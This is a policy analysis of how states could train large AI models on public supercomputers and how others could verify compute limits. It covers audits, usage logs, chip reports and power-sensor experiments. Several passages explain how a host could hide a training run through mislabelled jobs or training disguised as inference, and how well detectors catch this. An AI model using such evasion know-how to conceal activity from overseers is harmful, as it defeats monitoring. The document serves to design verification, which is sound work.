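This discretion has good uses. In early 2020 Oak Ridge gave researchers discretionary time on Summit, Frontier's predecessor, to screen drug compounds against the new coronavirus. Waiting for an annual call would have delayed the work by months. An agreement that abolished discretionary time would make public supercomputers less useful for urgent research, which is one of the reasons governments buy them, and probably no host state would accept it.

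The Genesis Mission may increase the government's own use. Participating agencies must use the Department's platform, but the order sets no percentage of machine time for them. The Department could fit that work into ALCC and discretionary time, or reduce INCITE's share. Either choice would be lawful, and outside applicants would mainly notice that fewer hours were available.

### Taking a whole machine out of public use

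A government may also stop sharing the machine. Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, began using its supercomputer Venado in 2024 for unclassified research, including AI research. In January 2025 OpenAI and the laboratory announced that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would run on Venado for scientists at all three weapons laboratories. Los Alamos moved the machine to a classified network that year.

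The Department of Energy owns Venado, and the move broke no known rule. The announced purpose was to run an existing model for national security research, which is very different from training a new one. The processors and the building stayed the same, but outsiders could learn less because the laboratory could no longer discuss users, projects and usage openly. If Venado had been a declared facility in a permitted-use tier, other states would have lost most of their view of it within months, for reasons unrelated to the agreement.

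Los Alamos is now preparing two successors, Mission and Vision. According to the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026), Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build both around Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, with full deployment expected in 2027 and 2028. The platform is meant for both conventional simulation and AI agents. The head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department's nuclear weapons agency, presented the partnership as a response to the Genesis Mission.

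When the partners announced the pair in October 2025, they described Mission as being for classified national security work and Vision as being for unclassified research, building on Venado. The Department's July 2026 announcement does not repeat this division. If the division still holds, an agreement could consider only Vision for a permitted-use tier. But Venado also began as the unclassified machine, which is a reason for caution. A promise about a machine's role would need to cover its whole life, or at least require notice before the role changed.

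On EuroHPC machines, a host state cannot simply make such a switch while the Joint Undertaking owns the machine and the Union has a right to half its time. That protection can end five years after a large or AI-optimised machine passes its acceptance test. The Governing Board may then sell the machine, have it dismantled, or transfer it to the operator, which pays its remaining value. For mid-range machines, the transfer is compulsory once the machine has fully depreciated.

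After a transfer, the Union's share of computing time would probably lapse. The Regulation, as amended by the Council of the European Union in 2024, defines a EuroHPC supercomputer as one that the Joint Undertaking owns or co-owns, and Article 17 covers only those machines. The hosting agreement could reserve some time for the Union, but the law does not require it. JUPITER, which came into full service in 2025, could therefore become entirely German from about 2030. By then it would be slower than its successors, but still fast enough to exceed the thresholds in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues within days.

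### Open model training and allegations of military use

Several governments have already used public supercomputers to build language models, and have advertised the fact. In September 2025 two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a family of open models that they had trained on Alps, the centre's publicly funded machine. The larger version has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and learned from about 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so its training compute was about

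6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is six times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban a training run. Apertus was lawful, its developers published the model and documented its training data, and hardly anyone would call it dangerous. The case matters for an agreement because the computing centre that ran the machine was also one of the model's developers.

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center used MareNostrum 5, the EuroHPC machine it operates, to train the ALIA family of language models for a Spanish government programme. The host state, operator and developer were again closely connected, and the project was again public.

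In February 2015 the US Commerce Department added China's National University of Defense Technology and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations on it. The university had used American processors to build the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers, and the Department said it believed both were being used in "nuclear explosive activities". In April 2021 the Department added the centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, along with three chip companies, for activities that supported China's military actors, its military modernisation or its weapons of mass destruction programmes.

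These are allegations. To list an organisation, US officials need reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that it has acted or may act against American security or foreign policy interests. No court tests the evidence before a listing, and the Department did not publish it. China objected to the listings. The United States is also an interested party. It competes with China in supercomputing and runs its own weapons simulations on state machines.

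Even if every allegation were correct, China would not necessarily have broken any limit. It is a recognised nuclear weapon state, and no treaty forbids it from simulating warheads on its own computers. The listings do show that another government was unwilling to accept outside scientific users as proof that a public supercomputing centre was civilian. Without access to the operators, that government relied on intelligence it could not or would not share. Members of an agreement on AI training would face the same difficulty if they had to prove a violation to one another.

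There seems to be no public case of a state proven to have broken a binding limit on the use of its own supercomputer. This is weak evidence that states comply, because hardly any such limits have existed and few outsiders have been able to check compliance.

### How much training fits into these routes

How much these routes matter depends on how many operations they provide. That number depends on the number of processors, the peak speed of each, and the utilisation. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a training job achieves, and it is below 100% because processors spend time waiting for data or for one another.

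The Commission's 2025 proposal, in the version circulated by the Council of the European Union, describes the 25,000 processors of the largest AI Factories as enough only for "middle-range" AI models. Assume that each processor has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about right for Nvidia's H100 generation at 16-bit precision, and that utilisation is 40%. Then:

25,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 10¹⁹ FLOP per second,

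or about 8.6 × 10²³ per day. The table gives the time that such a machine would need to reach three levels of training compute. The last column gives the fraction of the machine's year that each run would take up.

| Training compute | Whole machine | Half the time (a typical host's share) | 5% of the time | Fraction of one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 28 hours | 2.3 days | 23 days | 0.3% |
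| 10²⁵ FLOP | 12 days | 23 days | 230 days | 3% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 116 days | 230 days | 6.3 years | 32% |

A host with half the time would have about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year.

JUPITER's result is close to this. Its 16-bit peak, derived earlier, is about 20 exaFLOP per second, so at 40% utilisation it would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 14 days. At 50% it would take 12 days, and at 20%, which would be poor, 29 days. Utilisation therefore changes the time by a factor of two or three, but it doesn't change the conclusion for a limit of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵, because even 29 days fits easily into Germany's half of the year.

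Frontier is older, and AMD designed its processors with simulation in mind. It has 37,632 processors, each with a 16-bit peak of about 3.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. In 2023, Oak Ridge researchers tested training large language models on Frontier and reached between 32% and 38% of peak. At 35%, the whole machine would deliver about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and would take about 23 days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP.

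The same method gives a rough annual total for each route. The figures below assume 40% utilisation on Nvidia machines and 35% on AMD ones, with no interruptions. They show what the machine time could supply, not what anyone has done with it.

| Route | Time used | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden's part of LUMI | 3.5% of the machine | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| One strategic project on JUPITER | 5% of the Union's half | 6 × 10²⁴ |
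| Discretionary time on Frontier | 20% of the machine | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Venado after its move | Whole machine, about 2,560 AI processors | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Germany's share of JUPITER | Half the machine | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| A state's share of an AI Gigafactory | 17% of 100,000 processors | 2 × 10²⁶ |

Every row in the table exceeds 10²⁴ FLOP, including the allotment of a country with a 3.5% share of a machine hosted by another country. Smaller awards also matter if an agreement sets a lower monitoring threshold. A typical discretionary award on Frontier, 15,000 to 20,000 node-hours, could supply 3 to 4 × 10²² FLOP. That is far below a ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP but above the 10²² FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would require approval.

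The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Germany's share of JUPITER would need four years to match that, and by then the resulting model would be out of date. Developers of the leading 2026 models generally do not publish their training compute, but it is probably higher. A host state could therefore easily exceed a strict limit on today's public machines, but it could not build a competitive frontier model from scratch. A Gigafactory would change this, because 100,000 processors at the assumed speed would together reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about five months, and newer processors are faster than the ones assumed here.

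These figures exaggerate the danger in some respects. Public machines have repairs and crowded queues, a ministry would need people who can manage a very large training run, and few host governments would shut out their own scientists for months. But the calculation also leaves out factors that increase the danger. Training partly at 8-bit precision can nearly double the speed. A state could also start from a published model and train it further, which takes much less computing than training one from scratch. Better training methods mean that a given number of operations produces a more capable model each year, which alone would require regular revision of a limit written only in FLOP.

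The cases so far use time that is openly the host's own. The last two columns of the first table cover time that the operator records as something else. If 5% of the machine's hours went to a training run labelled as climate modelling or system tests, the run would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over three weeks but would need most of a year to reach 10²⁵. In practice it would take longer, because a job kept small to avoid notice gets fewer processors at a time.

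The lower the compute limit, the more complete the usage records would have to be. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, another state could tolerate a large gap in the records, because a forbidden run would occupy about a third of the machine's year. With a limit of 10²⁵, it would need to account for about 97% of the time. The 22 million unexplained node-hours on Frontier, at 35% utilisation, could supply about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for four runs of that size. With a limit of 10²⁴ on a machine like JUPITER, the records could leave no more than about a day of full-machine time unexplained per year, which is less than routine maintenance usually takes.

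## Audits, courts and co-owners as limits on the host state

A host state may object that other governments do not need to see its operator's records, because someone else already checks them. Auditors examine public supercomputers, courts hear disputes about them, and in Europe the machine may belong to a body the host state does not control. A ministry that wanted to hide a large training run would have to evade all of these checks.

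EuroHPC is the best example of outside ownership as a check on the host state. The Joint Undertaking owns JUPITER and the other high-end machines outright, and it entrusts each one to an operator under a hosting agreement. How useful such a check is to an agreement on AI training depends on whether it covers machine hours, money or the content of jobs. A financial audit, for example, could account for all the spending on a supercomputer without showing what it had computed.

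### The EuroHPC hosting agreement

Article 10 of the Council of the European Union's 2021 Regulation sets out what every hosting agreement must contain. The operator must arrange a certified audit of the machine's operating costs and its users' access times. By the end of each January, it must also give the Governing Board the results of an audit and usage figures for the previous year. Neither clause mentions the Union's share, so both appear to cover the host's share too.

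A draft for a mid-range machine in Greece, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *Hosting Agreement* (2022), has the details. JUPITER's own agreement may differ, but it has to contain the same elements. Under the Greek draft:

- The operator stores data on access time and resource usage "in a traceable and auditable way". It keeps audit records online for at least 90 days and then offline, normally for as long as the agreement lasts.
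- Each month it measures how much of the machine's capacity users consumed, and whether the Joint Undertaking received its full percentage.
- The Joint Undertaking may audit the allocation and use of the machine's resources. It may also visit the site on seven days' notice and bring outside experts.
- The operator must prevent "political or national affinity" from compromising its impartial performance of the contract, and must report any such conflict without delay.

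The last of these would apply if a ministry ordered the operator to falsify usage records. The order would create this kind of conflict, and the operator's contract would require it to tell the owner.

If the operator persistently fails to perform on time, the Joint Undertaking can claim 20% of the cost of a computing hour for every hour of delay, up to €1 million a year, which is a small sum for a government. If the operator commits a serious breach and does not fix it within 60 days, the Joint Undertaking can end the agreement and move the machine to another operator. The first operator's liability is normally capped at the machine's residual value, but there is no cap for wilful misconduct.

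A host state cannot easily negotiate its way out of these terms. In December 2024 the EuroHPC Governing Board approved model hosting agreements for AI Factories, and any deviation from them needs the Board's prior approval (EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, 2024).

These checks protect the Union's half of a machine well. If Germany took 60% of JUPITER's time instead of 50%, the shortfall would show up in monthly figures like those in the Greek draft, and researchers waiting for their jobs to run would probably complain sooner.

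Audits do much less to limit Germany's use of its own half. The Greek draft leaves the host state to define and run the allocation of its share, and sets no limit on training compute. A large language-model training run on that share would therefore break no rule, and an auditor who found it would have nothing to report. The draft also sets a monthly usage target of more than 75%, which a long training run would help the operator meet.

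The same target would let an operator conceal a lot of computing, because one that reported 76% would not have to explain the other 24%. On JUPITER, at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, a quarter of a month could supply about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban a run.

### What EU auditors and courts examine

Article 28 of the Regulation gives auditors access to the Joint Undertaking's own "sites and premises". The Joint Undertaking has its seat in Luxembourg, while JUPITER is in Jülich. Auditors' access to an operator's site comes from Article 28(3), which requires contracts to give audit rights to the Commission, the Joint Undertaking, the European Court of Auditors, the EU's anti-fraud office and the European Public Prosecutor's Office. The last two investigate fraud and other illegal activity that harms the Union's finances, so they would probably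 have no grounds to act on a training run that used computing time Germany had paid for.

The European Court of Auditors checks the Joint Undertaking every year. For 2024 it found the accounts reliable and the payments legal, but drew attention to a possible loss of up to €88.4 million on advances to one supplier. It also traced five randomly chosen grant payments to the organisations that had received them, and found weak supervision of staff time records in one project and wrongly calculated staff costs in another. As one would expect from an audit of accounts and payments, none of the observations concerns machine time or what anyone computed.

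The auditors also reported that 14 of the 39 additional posts granted to the Joint Undertaking in 2021 were still vacant at the end of 2024. At that time it had 40 staff to manage supercomputers in several countries and a programme of about €7 billion. It has the right to inspect an operator's logs, but it may have few people who could do so.

Hosting agreements give the EU courts jurisdiction over disputes between the Joint Undertaking and the operator. A foreign government is not a party to these agreements, so it could not sue under them. Enforcement would be stronger if the Union itself joined an agreement on AI training. The Commission could then take a member state to the Court of Justice for breaking it, and the Court can fine a state that ignores its judgment.

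The Commission would still need evidence, and Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a member state withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. The Court can review a refusal, but a judgment may take years, while the host's share of JUPITER could supply 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month.

### Governance of the AI Gigafactories

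The Union will have a smaller stake in the AI Gigafactories. Under Article 12b, which the Council of the European Union added in 2026, the Union contributes up to 17% of the capital cost, and the Joint Undertaking owns only the matching part of the computing infrastructure, for at least five years. The Union may instead commit to buying computing time of the same value, in which case it would apparently own none of the infrastructure.

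The yearly audit is also narrower than under the 2021 Regulation, which requires data on "the use of access time". Article 12b(17)(l) requires data only on the Union's access time. If the Union has 17% of a Gigafactory's access time, the report leaves out the other 83%. In a Gigafactory with 100,000 processors, at the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, the unreported time could supply about 10²⁷ FLOP a year, roughly twice Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4.

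Each participating state that supports a Gigafactory must sign an agreement with the Joint Undertaking that covers the state's access time, its schedule, and reporting and audit requirements. Negotiators could use that agreement to make the state report what it ran during that time, although the Regulation does not require this.

Each Gigafactory will also have a public governance body, made up of the Commission and the states that fund the facility. Under Article 12b(18), the consortium needs this body's prior approval for any "significant change in the strategic purpose" of the facility. It also needs approval for a change of ultimate ownership, for moving critical assets out of the Union, and for access agreements with foreign entities that might raise security concerns.

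The purpose clause could matter in a case like Venado's, because the governance body would have to agree before a consortium could turn a Gigafactory open to researchers into a classified military site. A frontier training run, however, would fall within a Gigafactory's existing purpose, since the Regulation defines a Gigafactory as a facility for developing and running "very large AI models".

Voting rules also limit what co-owners can do to a host that resists them. When the Governing Board decides on a governance body, the Union has half the votes and the funding states divide the other half in proportion to what they pay. A decision needs 75% of the votes, so the Commission can block it alone, and so can a state that provides more than half of the national money.

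The law also requires each Gigafactory's hosting agreement to provide for "scrutiny and control" by the Union, to protect the Union's strategic interests. How far this goes will depend on the contracts. The *Tender Specifications* (2026) date from August, and the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's slides for bidders list a model framework contract, to be followed by specific contracts.

### Inspectors general and Congress

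Frontier has no co-owner, so its oversight comes from other parts of the US government. The Department of Energy's inspector general audits the Department and its contractors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates for Congress. Congressional committees approve the Department's budget and can summon its officials.

In some ways these bodies have more power than the EU's auditors. They can review a programme's legality and management as well as its accounts, and staff with security clearances can examine classified work. A committee chaired by the president's opponents would have a political reason to ask what had been trained on Frontier. If Congress had passed a legal limit on training compute, an inspector general could check whether the Department was complying with it.

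The president can remove an inspector general after giving Congress 30 days' notice and the reasons. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without that notice. A federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful that September but did not reinstate anyone. An agreement that relied on an inspector general would therefore depend partly on the government's willingness to keep one who caused it trouble.

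The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NASA's High-End Computing Capabilities* (2024) shows what such an official looks for. Data Center Dynamics reported that the auditors found NASA's five supercomputers, housed at two centres, inadequate for the agency's missions, partly because they relied mainly on conventional processors. The systems at the California centre had only 48 graphics processors, the chips normally used to train AI.

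Management was also a problem, because NASA ran the machines from within its Earth science research programme instead of as a central service. According to the findings quoted in NASA Watch's *OIG*, one scientist was responsible for computing at both centres on top of other duties. Carreau's *NASA IG Calls For Supercomputer Reforms* reported that the auditors also wanted NASA to reduce its cybersecurity risks. The NASA Office of Inspector General (2024) warned that without changes the agency's computing would probably constrain future missions.

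This audit examined the machines much more directly than the European one did. It covered capacity, management and security, and the main problem it identified was that NASA had too little computing. None of these findings concerns the content of jobs. There was little reason to look for a large training run, since all five machines together had a peak of about 37 petaFLOP per second and would have needed more than a year to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. An inspector general who audited Frontier today would have more reason to look, but only if the audit covered training compute.

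Section 6 of the Genesis Mission order requires the Secretary of Energy to report to the President each year on the platform's computing resources, users, research results and partnerships. The first report is due by 24 November 2026. The order does not require the Secretary to publish the report or send it to Congress. The report goes from the official who runs the platform to the official who can change its rules, so it may help the government manage the programme but is a poor substitute for an audit.

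| Check | Hours | Money | Content of jobs | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC operator's yearly report | Yes, apparently for the whole machine | Operating costs | No | The Governing Board |
| EuroHPC site visit, under the Greek draft | Yes | Yes | Only if needed to check compliance with the hosting agreement | The Joint Undertaking, in confidence |
| European Court of Auditors, 2024 accounts | No | Yes | No | The public |
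| Gigafactory yearly report | The Union's share only | Not specified | No | The Governing Board |
| Gigafactory governance body | No | Major restructuring | Only the facility's overall purpose | The Commission and the funding states |
| NASA inspector general, 2024 | Capacity compared with need | Not a main finding | No | Congress and the public |
| Genesis Mission report | Computing resources in general | Not specified | Research results in summary | The President |

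### Protection for staff who report a hidden run

The operator's engineers may know more than any auditor because they can see what the machine is running. A large training run would need a team of them for weeks or months, and any of them could report it. How well the law protects that person depends on what they report and to whom.

A 2019 EU directive protects workers who report breaches of certain EU laws, including those on the Union's financial interests. It leaves national security to the member states, and Germany's implementing law excludes reports containing information about national security or the state's essential security interests. German law would probably protect an engineer at Jülich who reported that the ministry was taking the Union's machine time, but probably not one who reported a secret defence project in Germany's own half.

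Frontier's engineers work for a contractor, UT-Battelle. US law protects contractors' employees who report a violation of law related to the contract, gross mismanagement or a danger to public safety. The protection covers reports to Congress, an inspector general, GAO and several other American recipients, but not reports to foreign governments or international bodies. Giving classified information to a foreign government without authority is a crime, even if the information shows that a treaty was broken.

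Staff disclosure therefore strengthens domestic oversight, and it may deter a ministry that needs dozens of people to keep quiet. Another state would benefit only if the American or German recipient acted on the report and let the result become known.

### National security exemptions and the White House accord

The EU's AI Act applies to public authorities as well as companies. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it requires the developer to notify the Commission of such a model. A ministry that trained one on JUPITER and put it on the market would have to notify the Commission too. This is one of the few legal duties to tell an outside body about training compute.

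A ministry can fairly easily avoid the duty to notify. Under Article 2(3), the EU AI Act does not affect member states' powers over national security or apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. A system that the ministry also used for civilian work would be covered. But the Act also excludes most research and development before a product reaches the market, so a ministry could train a model and keep it in the laboratory without notifying anyone.

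In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature a convention on AI that also covers public authorities. Under Article 3, a party need not apply it to activities that protect national security interests, provided those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention excludes national defence entirely. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The research exclusion alone would cover most training runs.

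The exemptions in both texts show what governments tend to ask for when an AI rule would apply to them. They are not defects in a verification system, since neither text was meant to cap training compute. But an agreement on AI training that copied the exemptions would have little effect on a state-run machine, because the host state would decide which of its projects concerned national security.

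The most recent American commitments concern companies. In September 2026 President Trump and a group of companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In December, Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The list includes no federal laboratory, and as reported, the auditors will examine those six companies and not the Department of Energy. They might come across work that a company did on a government machine, but they would have no evident right to ask the Department what else ran there.

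### What another government could obtain

A government's access to EuroHPC records depends mainly on whether it belongs to the Joint Undertaking. France and Poland have seats on the Governing Board, which receives the operators' yearly reports, so they can compare JUPITER's recorded hours with its capacity and ask about any gap. The United States and China, which have no seats, can read the published audits and Board decisions, such as the one that gave time to Destination Earth, but the documents from checks and audits are confidential under the Greek draft.

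Freedom-of-information laws are also unlikely to fill the gap. In the EU, only citizens and people or organisations based in the Union have a right to EU documents, and the institutions must refuse requests if disclosure would harm public security, defence or international relations. Foreigners can use the US law, but it exempts classified information and bars intelligence agencies from releasing records to foreign governments.

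If the United States had to decide whether JUPITER could enter a permitted-use tier, it would learn from the published audit that the Joint Undertaking's accounts were in order. The operator's yearly report would be far more useful, because the United States should be able to use it to account for the hours in both halves of the machine. But the operator would have labelled the runs itself, so a run that took 5% of the machine's time and was labelled as climate modelling could pass unnoticed.

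European law already offers a way for outsiders to check more than the report. The Greek draft allows the Joint Undertaking to authorise an outside body to carry out audits and site visits. Those visits are currently meant to check compliance with the hosting agreement, so the parties would first have to add a limit on training compute to that agreement. The host state could not veto such a visit under the draft, although the operator would have to agree to the amendment. The Department of Energy owns Frontier and is part of the host state, and outside inspectors would need its consent.

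## What other states can check without inspecting the operators

The Department of Energy may want other governments to accept Frontier while keeping outside inspectors away from it. It could publish more about its projects, send usage logs abroad, or let a foreign team fit a sealed meter to the power supply. A negotiator might call any of these verification "without inspection", though they give outsiders very different amounts of access.

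### Three meanings of "without inspection"

"Without inspecting the operators" can mean that nobody from another state ever visits the site. In that case, other governments have to rely on what the host publishes or sends them, supplier disclosures, satellite images and intelligence.

Checking without inspecting the operators can also mean a single visit, in which foreign technicians install and seal a meter or a network recorder. Nobody comes back to examine the seal, so other states depend on the device to detect and report tampering.

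"Without inspecting the operators" can also mean that foreign technicians return to their own equipment but have no continuing access to the operator's staff and records. They may check seals, replace a faulty meter and copy its readings under escort, but they are not allowed to interview an administrator or look at the job queue.

A host that offers verification without inspection should say which visits it will accept. A single visit to install sensors probably won't be enough for long, because supercomputer operators replace cables and processors, and EuroHPC's rules now allow repeated upgrades. New racks would have no sensors until somebody came back to fit them.

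*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten methods in a related way. "National technical means" need little or no access, "access-dependent" methods need the host's approval, and "hardware-dependent" methods need rules about the chips. The table lists the minimum access each measure would need at a public supercomputer.

| Measure | Least access | Who produces the data | Could the host alter it? | What it can show about frontier training |
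|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and published awards | No visit | The host and its allocation programmes | Yes, and it can leave projects out | What the host says it ran |
| Chip purchase records | No visit | The chip maker and system builder | Only if it has power over those companies | The most the machine could compute |
| Satellite images and outside power estimates | No visit | Other states and commercial firms | Not the images, but it can hide equipment from view | That a large machine exists, and roughly how much power it can use |
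| Usage logs | No visit | The operator | Yes | Nodes and hours for each job, under the operator's labels |
| Signed chip reports | No visit, once suitable chips are in place | The chips | Not if their security holds | The amount of computing, and perhaps whether it resembles training |
| Sealed power sensors | One visit, and probably more | Devices that other states control | Not if the seals hold, though it controls the work behind the readings | Whether the load resembles training and, weakly, how much computing took place |
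| Sealed network recorders | One visit, and probably more | Devices that other states control | As for power sensors | In principle, whether the traffic fits the declared jobs |

### Published records, purchases and satellite images

A host can declare a machine's size, its projects and the hours each one used. Published awards already disclose some of this for outside applicants' projects. All of this information comes from the host or from programmes it funds, so it is only the host's own account. It may still be useful later, when it can be compared with other evidence. If a state has declared a year of climate modelling, for example, an engineer, an intelligence report or an eventual inspection could contradict that declaration.

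Much of what the public knows about supercomputers already depends on what their operators choose to declare. The TOP500, a public ranking, lists Frontier's benchmark speed and its power draw during the test, roughly 25 megawatts, because Oak Ridge submitted the figures. Chinese centres have largely stopped submitting their newest machines, and outsiders know of at least two very large ones mainly from research papers and conference talks.

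Chip purchase records show how many processors of each type went into a machine. They are harder for most hosts to control because the chipmaker and the company that assembled the machine have their own copies. The United States could ask Nvidia, an American company, for its records of the processors in JUPITER. Germany would be in a weaker position with Frontier, because AMD, which made the processors, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which built the machine, are both subject to American law. A state that makes its own AI chips might control every copy of the record.

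Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies make the chips. For a machine whose location is known, purchase records mainly show the maximum computing it could do. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, JUPITER could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, so its purchase records could not rule out a run of 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Purchase records could rule out such runs only for much smaller systems, such as NASA's five supercomputers. Records of later purchases would also reveal upgrades that raised the maximum.

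Satellites can photograph a building, its cooling equipment and its electrical substation, and infrared images can show heat. An analyst can use these images to estimate how much power the site could draw. But a busy supercomputer draws a lot of power whether it is modelling the climate or training a language model.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list 15 supplementary methods, including satellite images, supplier information and open-source intelligence. They consider these too limited in scope, or too easy to get around, to settle any of their main verification questions. Several of the methods are mainly useful for finding hidden data centres. A public supercomputer is not hidden, so other states instead need to know whether the host has accounted for the machine's use.

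*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that a state acting alone cannot reliably learn in detail what other states compute. Unilateral methods can still help it form a general picture of another state's investment in chips and power.

Espionage might reveal more, and Baker and colleagues treat national intelligence as a full layer of verification because it may work without the host's cooperation. They also note that its results would be harder for third parties to verify, as with the American export listings of Chinese supercomputing centres.

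### Usage logs and re-running science jobs

An operator could send its usage logs abroad every month. These would be the most detailed record available without a visit, but the operator can alter them, so other states need something independent to compare them with.

Another state could check a public supercomputer's logs by choosing jobs at random, asking for the program and input data, and running them on its own supercomputer. Most commercial data centres could not offer this test, but much scientific software is open, and EuroHPC's rules require many users to share what they learn. If a job logged as using 2,000 nodes for a day finished in a tenth of the time on similar hardware, the operator would have to explain the difference. Re-running 1% of JUPITER's work for a year would take about four days on an equally fast machine.

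Baker and colleagues suggest something close to this for AI data centres that also do other work. Their options include designing a re-running protocol for each kind of non-AI job, showing the verifier the details where the work is not sensitive, and moving non-AI work to other kinds of chip. The last option would suit a new facility better than a supercomputer whose users have spent years adapting their programs to its graphics processors.

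A successful re-run shows that the declared job could account for the recorded time, but not that the job ran on those nodes. Baker and colleagues warn that a state may be able to present results it never computed, so re-running needs to be combined with other tests. People running defence projects and companies with trade secrets are also unlikely to hand over their code, even though theirs may be the projects another state most wants to check.

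### Signed reports from the chips

If the chips reported their own activity, other states would not need to rely on the operator's logs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes meters inside a chip that count clock cycles or other signs of activity, ideally within a protected area that ordinary software cannot change. The chip would sign each report with a secret key, and any later change would invalidate the signature. Reports could show how much computing the chip did or whether it resembled AI work. A more ambitious version would prove particular facts about a job without revealing its code or data.

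Such reports would work very well for verifying a limit on training compute if the host could not extract the key or tamper with the meter. Baker and colleagues doubt that present chips are secure enough. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. A host state has far more money than a student, and it has physical possession of the chips. For 2024, Intel counted 55 newly discovered vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies for protecting data and checking software.

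Manufacturers usually cannot repair hardware flaws after production, so better security may require new chips. At the $30,000 per chip that Baker and colleagues assume, replacing the 25,000 processors in one of the largest AI Factories would cost $750 million. Signed reports are therefore more realistic for a machine that a government has not yet ordered than for Frontier or JUPITER.

### Experiments on recognising training

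Training can leave a recognisable pattern because it repeats the same cycle. The chips process a batch of data, work out how to adjust the model, exchange their results and update the model. On a large run, power use rises while the chips compute and falls while they exchange data, about once a second. Inference, or running a finished model, has no update step. In 2026, several groups tested whether software could tell training from inference.

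In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine counters already built into Nvidia processors, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. They took readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine processor models. The runs covered training, inference and other work, including 65 runs of scientific computing. Rahman and Tajdari then fitted a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new recordings into categories.

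In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured a single Nvidia H200 from outside the chip by clamping a probe around its power cables and taking ten million readings a second. They made 930 ordinary recordings, each five seconds long, of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. They made another 680 recordings of training that they had disguised as inference.

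Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of processor and probe for a different test. The detector learned only from recordings of permitted work (inference and idling), with no examples of AI training, and raised an alarm when the current looked different. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current with a model of 168 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards.

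A power meter for a whole facility would be easier to install than a probe on every processor. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter's readings and searched them for the rhythm of training, which repeats roughly once a second. The rhythm drifts during a real run, so their method tracks it. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

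| Study | What the operator could not do | Main result | Result for disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari: counters in the chip | Alter or replace the readings | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected for the hardest unfamiliar disguises |
| Gargiulo and Kulp: probe on one processor | Touch the probe | 97% accuracy on models new to the classifier | At least 99% detected for three disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an added rule |
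| Kimpson: probe on one processor | Touch the probe | One alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work | At least 99.9% of five-second windows flagged |
| Kimpson and colleagues: simulated facility meter | Touch the meter | At least 96% of undisguised runs detected in five minutes, with 1% false alarms | As few as 27% of five-minute windows flagged, but at least 87% of runs within a day |

None of the four studies relied on an honest operator; each let the operator reshape the work to look like something else but protected the measurement itself. Protecting the external probes requires seals and physical security, while protecting the counters requires hardware that does not yet exist in secure form. Rahman and Tajdari say their result holds only if the verifier can read the counters through a tamper-resistant path, authenticate the data on the way out and confirm that nobody has replaced the monitoring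 software.

Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises also reduced training speed by between 28% and 69%. The disguise that worked best in the facility simulation would have required about 93% more computing to reach the same result, according to a small training experiment. On Germany's half of JUPITER, that would nearly halve what a hidden run could achieve in a year, from 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to the equivalent of about 7 × 10²⁵. This would be a real deterrent to the largest runs but would do little to deter runs near a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

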